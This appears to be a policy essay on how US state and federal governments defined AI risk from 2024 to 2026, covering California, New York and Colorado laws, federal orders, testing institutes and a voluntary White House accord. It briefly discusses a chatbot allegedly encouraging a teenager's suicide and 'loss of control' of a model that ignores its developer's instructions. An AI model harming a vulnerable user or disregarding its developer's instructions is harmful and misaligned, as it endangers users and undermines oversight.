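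From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. An update may be necessary soon, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The yearly review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature and signed them in March 2026. The final version uses California's thresholds for models and companies. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator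 that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The negotiations cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, the same law firm reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine for a repeated violation in New York would therefore be 0.015 per cent of sales, compared with 3 per cent in the EU. Illinois has since gone further than either state by requiring yearly independent audits, according to Yam News.

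### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado's 2024 law covered "high-risk" AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those organisations also had to assess each system's effects every year. The law was due to take effect in February 2026.

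Colorado's AI Act never took effect. A special session of the legislature in August 2025 considered rewriting the law but only postponed its start to the end of June 2026, according to Government Technology. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, mainly on free-speech grounds. The US Department of Justice then asked to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) calls this the first federal intervention in a suit against a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement, and in May the legislature repealed the law and passed a narrower one.

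From 1 January 2027, organisations must tell people when software materially influences such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, they must explain the software's role to that person within 30 days. The person can correct false data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. The 2024 law would likewise have given people an appeal with human review, where technically feasible. The main change is the removal of that law's duty to look for and prevent discrimination.

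Explaining decisions one at a time is a poor way to find discrimination, because each applicant sees only her own result. In the earlier example, hiring software wrongly rejects 20,000 speakers of a regional dialect. If 5 per cent of them ask for a human review and all succeed, 19,000 remain rejected, and nobody has had to compare dialect speakers with other applicants.

Both sides are still trying to change the result. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer groups want stronger rules.

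### One death under each law

Suppose a 16-year-old dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot built on a frontier model, as Adam Raine's parents allege happened to their son. Suppose also that all these laws apply.

SB 1047 would not have covered one person's death, because it required mass casualties. SB 53 requires more than 50 victims in a single incident, and one of three kinds of behaviour. Encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, but it isn't one of the crimes SB 53 lists, which are murder, assault, extortion and theft. Even 51 such deaths would probably not count, because they would happen in 51 separate conversations. The single-incident requirement excludes a great deal of possible harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal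 planning each week.

A single death could matter under SB 53 in one way. Companies must report any "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes even one death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define loss of control, so the parents could argue that a chatbot that ignored its developer's instructions was out of control, and the company could reply that its safeguards had only failed. New York's law also focuses on catastrophes, so it would not help the parents much more.

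Neither of Colorado's laws on automated decisions would apply, since the chatbot didn't decide whether the boy got a job, a loan or medical treatment. A law based on present harms can fail to cover a death as easily as one based on catastrophe if its drafters had a different harm in mind.

Since January 2026, California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has required operators to maintain a procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The main dispute in applying the law to a general assistant would be whether it is a "companion". The definition covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining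 a relationship over many conversations, which describes many general chatbots even if their makers sell them for office work.

New York has required similar safeguards since November 2025, and Colorado's chatbot rules are due in January 2027. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors' use of such tools. The Raines did not need these statutes to sue, because they relied on older law about defective products and wrongful death.

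### What state committees worried about

In *Regulating AI* (July 2026), Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues examined which harms state officials had in mind. They found 18 states whose AI committees had published reports, and they classified every risk in those reports using a list of 24 kinds of risk. They then compared the reports with the research literature behind that list.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
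|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

The committees focused mostly on present harms. Eleven of the 18 reports discussed unfair discrimination, three mentioned weapons or cyberattacks, and none mentioned AI with goals of its own. Yet California and New York now have laws that cover loss of control, and Colorado has dropped its duty to prevent discrimination. The reports suggest that talk of catastrophe had not distracted officials from present harms.

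The comparison has weaknesses. Most of the reports date from 2023 and 2024, and for California it uses an earlier report on generative AI instead of the expert report that led to SB 53. The research documents were about AI risk, whereas many of the committees were looking for uses for AI. They discussed benefits in more depth than risks in every sector, and mentioned no risks in agriculture. Industry was also well represented. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from companies and three from civic groups.

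### Changing the definition without a law

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (The White House, October 2023) defined AI risk broadly, opening with fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The revocation ended a plan for companies to report to the government when they trained models using more than 10^26 operations. Some of the order's practical effects survived. The administration's new instructions for federal agencies' own use of AI, issued in April 2025, still required tests and impact assessments before "high-impact" uses.

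That July the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. Companies follow the framework voluntarily, but Colorado's 2024 law had named its latest version as one of the standards for companies' risk management. A federal agency could therefore have changed what counted as good practice under a state law by editing the framework.

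Both governments also renamed the AI testing institutes they had set up around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse, such as fraud and child abuse images. This narrowed the official definition of AI risk more than it changed the institute's research. The institute still tested whether models could help with weapons and hacking, and it kept studying some effects on ordinary users, including persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots. In July 2025 it launched a fund for research on keeping AI under control.

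The American institute changed more. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's research partners, and added a priority on reducing "ideological bias". In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to act as industry's main contact in government and to examine foreign models. Its first big public report under the new name, in September 2025, compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, security and agreement with Chinese government narratives. The centre also continued to work with American developers on tests for biological and cyber dangers. Both institutes thus kept dangerous capabilities on their agendas but dropped fairness.

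The Trump administration later asked for more control over powerful models. An order of 2 June 2026 combined the promotion of AI with stronger defences for government and private computer systems, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. But in September a group of organisations was still asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)), so outsiders could not yet contest the definition of risk it used.

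### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect beyond human ability, but the order uses the term much more broadly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order adopts the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Under that definition, even a program that sorts CVs counts as Super Intelligence. California's governor responded by telling state agencies to keep the old term.

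The new name does not change who has legal duties, but a legal definition could. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). If Congress used a narrower definition in a law overriding the states, that definition could determine which state rules survived.

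On the same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In December they agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three steps due by 31 December 2026: an internal team to monitor safety, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

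None of these five commitments specifies a harm, a threshold or a deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor can check whether a company meets its own standard, but as things stand, it will mostly be the company that decides whether the standard should cover biological weapons, discrimination or suicidal teenagers. When the companies signed the accord, the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

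| | California's SB 53 | Colorado from 2027 | California's chatbot law | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined the hazard? | Legislators, after an expert report | Legislators, under pressure from industry and Washington | Legislators | The White House and six companies |
| In what unit? | Casualties or dollars in one incident | Decisions that go against a person | Safeguards for users, especially minors | Steps completed by a date |
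| Who has to prove what? | Developers have to publish their assessments, and the state has to prove a violation | The state has to prove a violation | An injured user has to prove a violation | Nobody has a legal burden |
| Who can revise it? | The legislature | The legislature, and the attorney general for details | The legislature | The signatories |

### Which definitions kept their scope and dates

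Federal attempts to override state AI laws have had mixed success. In 2025 Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, with the Senate voting 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and singled out Colorado's law. Colorado repealed it five months later, before a judge had ruled on it. In late November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan (*A view from DC*, 2026) still expected Colorado's replacement law and new Californian rules on automated decisions to take effect on 1 January 2027.

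| Definition | Adopted | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order covering many harms | October 2023 | Revoked after 15 months |
| Colorado, discrimination | May 2024 | Postponed, then repealed before it applied |
| California's SB 1047, catastrophe | August 2024, by the legislature | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53, catastrophe | September 2025 | Took effect on time in January 2026 |
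| California's SB 243, companion chatbots | October 2025 | Took effect on time in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, catastrophe | December 2025 | Narrowed, due in January 2027 |
| Colorado, notice and explanation | May 2026 | Due in January 2027 |

Laws aimed at catastrophe seem to have fared better than laws aimed at discrimination, but the duties they impose explain the pattern at least as well as the harms they address. California's SB 1047 also dealt with catastrophe, but it would have let the state punish a dangerous release, and it failed. The lighter version that passed mainly requires disclosure. Colorado also moved to a lighter law, giving up a duty to prevent discrimination but keeping a duty to explain decisions.

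The number of companies affected also matters. SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of rich developers, most of which already published safety frameworks. Colorado's law reached employers, banks, landlords and hospitals, so it had many more opponents. The Republican leader in Colorado's senate told CBS News that the law had driven some technology businesses away. The Trump administration also objected to laws on algorithmic discrimination in particular, which it claimed forced companies to take race and sex into account.

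Chatbot laws are the main exception to the pattern of light duties. They require working safeguards, and California's lets injured people sue. They are probably stricter because few politicians want to defend a chatbot that encourages a child's suicide. Even in his December 2025 order, Trump said the national law he wanted should not override state protections for children.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists Europe's postponement of its rules on hiring software among the concerns that led Colorado to rewrite its law. The two retreats are therefore only partly separate evidence that definitions based on use are fragile. The surviving laws are also very new. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December 2026, and no court had yet decided what "materially contribute" or "loss of control" means.
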